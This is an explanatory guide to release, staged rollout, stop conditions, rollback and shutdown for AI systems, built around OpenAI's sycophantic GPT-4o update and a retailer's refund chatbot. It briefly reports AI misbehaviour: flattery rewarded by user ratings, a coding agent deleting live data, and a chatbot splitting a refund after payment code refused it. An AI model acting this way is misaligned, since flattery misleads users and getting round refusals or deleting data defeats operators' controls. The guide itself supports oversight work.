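Most of the formal evidence was favourable. The company's standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users, people seemed to like the new model. Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users. The company used tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress. No release test measured sycophancy.

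Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were mainly concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account, based on interviews with employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

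Both accounts agree that OpenAI launched because the numbers were favourable, despite a vague objection from experienced people. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

Users liked being flattered and came back more often to the version that flattered them, so flattery improved the A/B test results. A larger test would probably just have made OpenAI more certain of a misleading result. OpenAI believed that the update's new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem, so the same preference would have influenced both the training and the test. OpenAI had also tested several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together may have caused the sycophancy.

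OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also added sycophancy tests, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests.

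Letting any uneasy tester block a release could delay good models. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers object to models that turn out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their impressions deserve. The retailer could let an objection delay a launch for two days while the tester and an engineer turn it into a test. For the objection "It feels too agreeable", the test could be 50 conversations in which customers confidently make weak claims. If the test finds no problem, the official can proceed, but the objection should stay in the record.

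### Staged rollout and stop conditions

A staged rollout provides evidence unavailable from any test before release, but a small company can't just copy the percentages that a large one uses. If 1% of customers used the retailer's chatbot, it would handle about 20 of the usual 2,000 refund requests in the first month, far too few to measure a failure rate of 1%.

The retailer can begin with a shadow stage instead. For a month, the chatbot makes a decision on every real refund request, but staff decide each case without seeing the chatbot's decision, and only the staff decisions count. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a clean record under human review may reflect the reviewer's skill. If staff corrected the chatbot's mistakes, the record would not show what the chatbot would do alone.

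Suppose the retailer accepts false refunds on at most 1% of requests. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a release gate that limits the chance of approving an agent whose true pass rate is below the requirement. Under this approach, the retailer would require the upper bound on the false refund rate, not just the observed rate, to be below 1%. With 600 requests, it could allow only one false refund, and a chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about four times out of five even though it meets the requirement. With 2,000 requests, the retailer could allow 12, and the same chatbot would pass about four times out of five, which justifies waiting for a full month of shadow running.

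Shadow running reveals little about fraud, since customers have no reason to attack a chatbot that isn't paying anyone. The retailer could next offer the chatbot to half its customers, which would produce 300 refund requests in about nine days. Staff would check all of them.

Stop conditions need numerical limits and a person responsible for acting on them before this stage begins, because people who have just launched a product tend to find reasons to continue. One order shown to the wrong customer should stop the chatbot's access to orders at once. For false refunds, the retailer might stop at the seventh in the first 300 requests, a limit it would reach about 3% of the time if the true rate were an acceptable 1%, and about 99% of the time if it were 5%. The employee on duty should act on either condition without calling a meeting.

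### Rollback and shutdown

Rolling back an AI system means restoring the earlier model, system prompt, tool definitions, filters and search index together. The GPT-4o withdrawal shows that a rollback can take time and restore a version with problems of its own. OpenAI knew by Sunday, April 27 that the model had a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effects quickly, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also one that OpenAI's chief executive had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

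The retailer should therefore choose its rollback version before launch and run the current tests on it. It cannot roll back to a version that uses a model the supplier has withdrawn. A first release has no earlier chatbot to restore, so the retailer must fall back on help-page search and support staff, and it must have enough staff to take over.

Shutdown means stopping the system altogether. Staff should first switch off refunds, then cancel pending payments, and finally take over unfinished conversations. The order matters because refunds already in progress could continue if staff closed the chat window first.

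Rolling back or shutting down an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. The retailer can prepare by listing each kind of action and what effects would remain. The last two rows below apply to agents with more powers than the refund chatbot has at launch.

| Action | After shutdown | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a refund | Staff can cancel it if the money has not left | Hold payments for 24 hours |
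| Pay a refund | The customer may not return it | Caps in code |
| Show a stranger's address | Nobody can make the stranger forget it | Access checks; a plan to warn the customer |
| Save a false fact to memory | A restored version may still use it | Label entries by version, so staff can remove them |
| Delete records | The data may be lost | No right to delete; separate backups |

Holding refunds for a day makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible. Customers would get their money a day later, which is a small drawback. At full use, about 53 approved refunds would be waiting at any time, and staff could check them all after an alarm.

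Some companies have taken such precautions only after an accident. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, mention a provider that separated its test and live databases only after a coding agent had deleted live data. The paper examines how much existing logs can show about the effect of a new control. If a log records that harm occurred but not when, nobody can tell whether an automatic stop would have prevented it or come too late. In their experiments, leaving out the timing raised the worst-case harm they had to assume by up to 2.5 times.

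Logs are even less informative when an agent may try again after a refusal. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to determine whether either of two controls that can refuse an action was acceptable, because the agent had never been refused in those runs. Similarly, the chatbot that split the refund on the coffee machine became dangerous only after the payment code rejected the refund. The retailer should count which past refunds new limits would have blocked, and also run the chatbot against those limits on the isolated copy.

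### A one-page decision record

The official's decision should fit on one page, with links to the full results. This invented example covers the refund chatbot after its month of shadow running.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Refund chatbot 1.0: dated model version, system prompt 14, order lookup and refund tools, current help-page index |
| Permitted use | Questions about products and orders; refunds up to 50 euros per order. Visitors who have not logged in can reach help pages only |
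| Hard gates | All passed: no access to another account's orders; refund caps hold under direct requests; refund switch works; an employee reconstructed the staged incident; no required result missing |
| False refunds | Limit 1%. Result: 7 in 2,000 real requests; 95% upper bound 0.7%. Passed |
| Correct answers | Limit 95% per language. English 98%; Polish 92%. **Polish failed** |
| Waiver | Head of customer service accepts the Polish result for 60 days. Staff answer Polish questions about returns while the editor corrects the pages |
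| Reported only | Average cost of 6 cents per conversation |
| Not tested | Conversations longer than 20 messages. The chatbot passes these to staff |
| Objection | One tester found it too willing to believe confident customers. A further 50 cases showed no extra refunds; the tester still has doubts |
| Accepted risk | Fraud below the caps, up to 2,500 euros a day in total; misleading answers without a link |
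| Decision | Release to half of customers. Hold payments for 24 hours; staff check the first 300 refund requests |
| Stop conditions | One order shown to the wrong customer, or seven false refunds in the first 300 requests. The employee on duty acts |
| Fallback | Refunds off; help-page search and support staff take over |
| Approval ends | On any change to the model, prompt, data, tools or user group, and after six months at the latest |
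| Signatures | Independent reviewer, with comments; head of customer service, who accepts the remaining risk |
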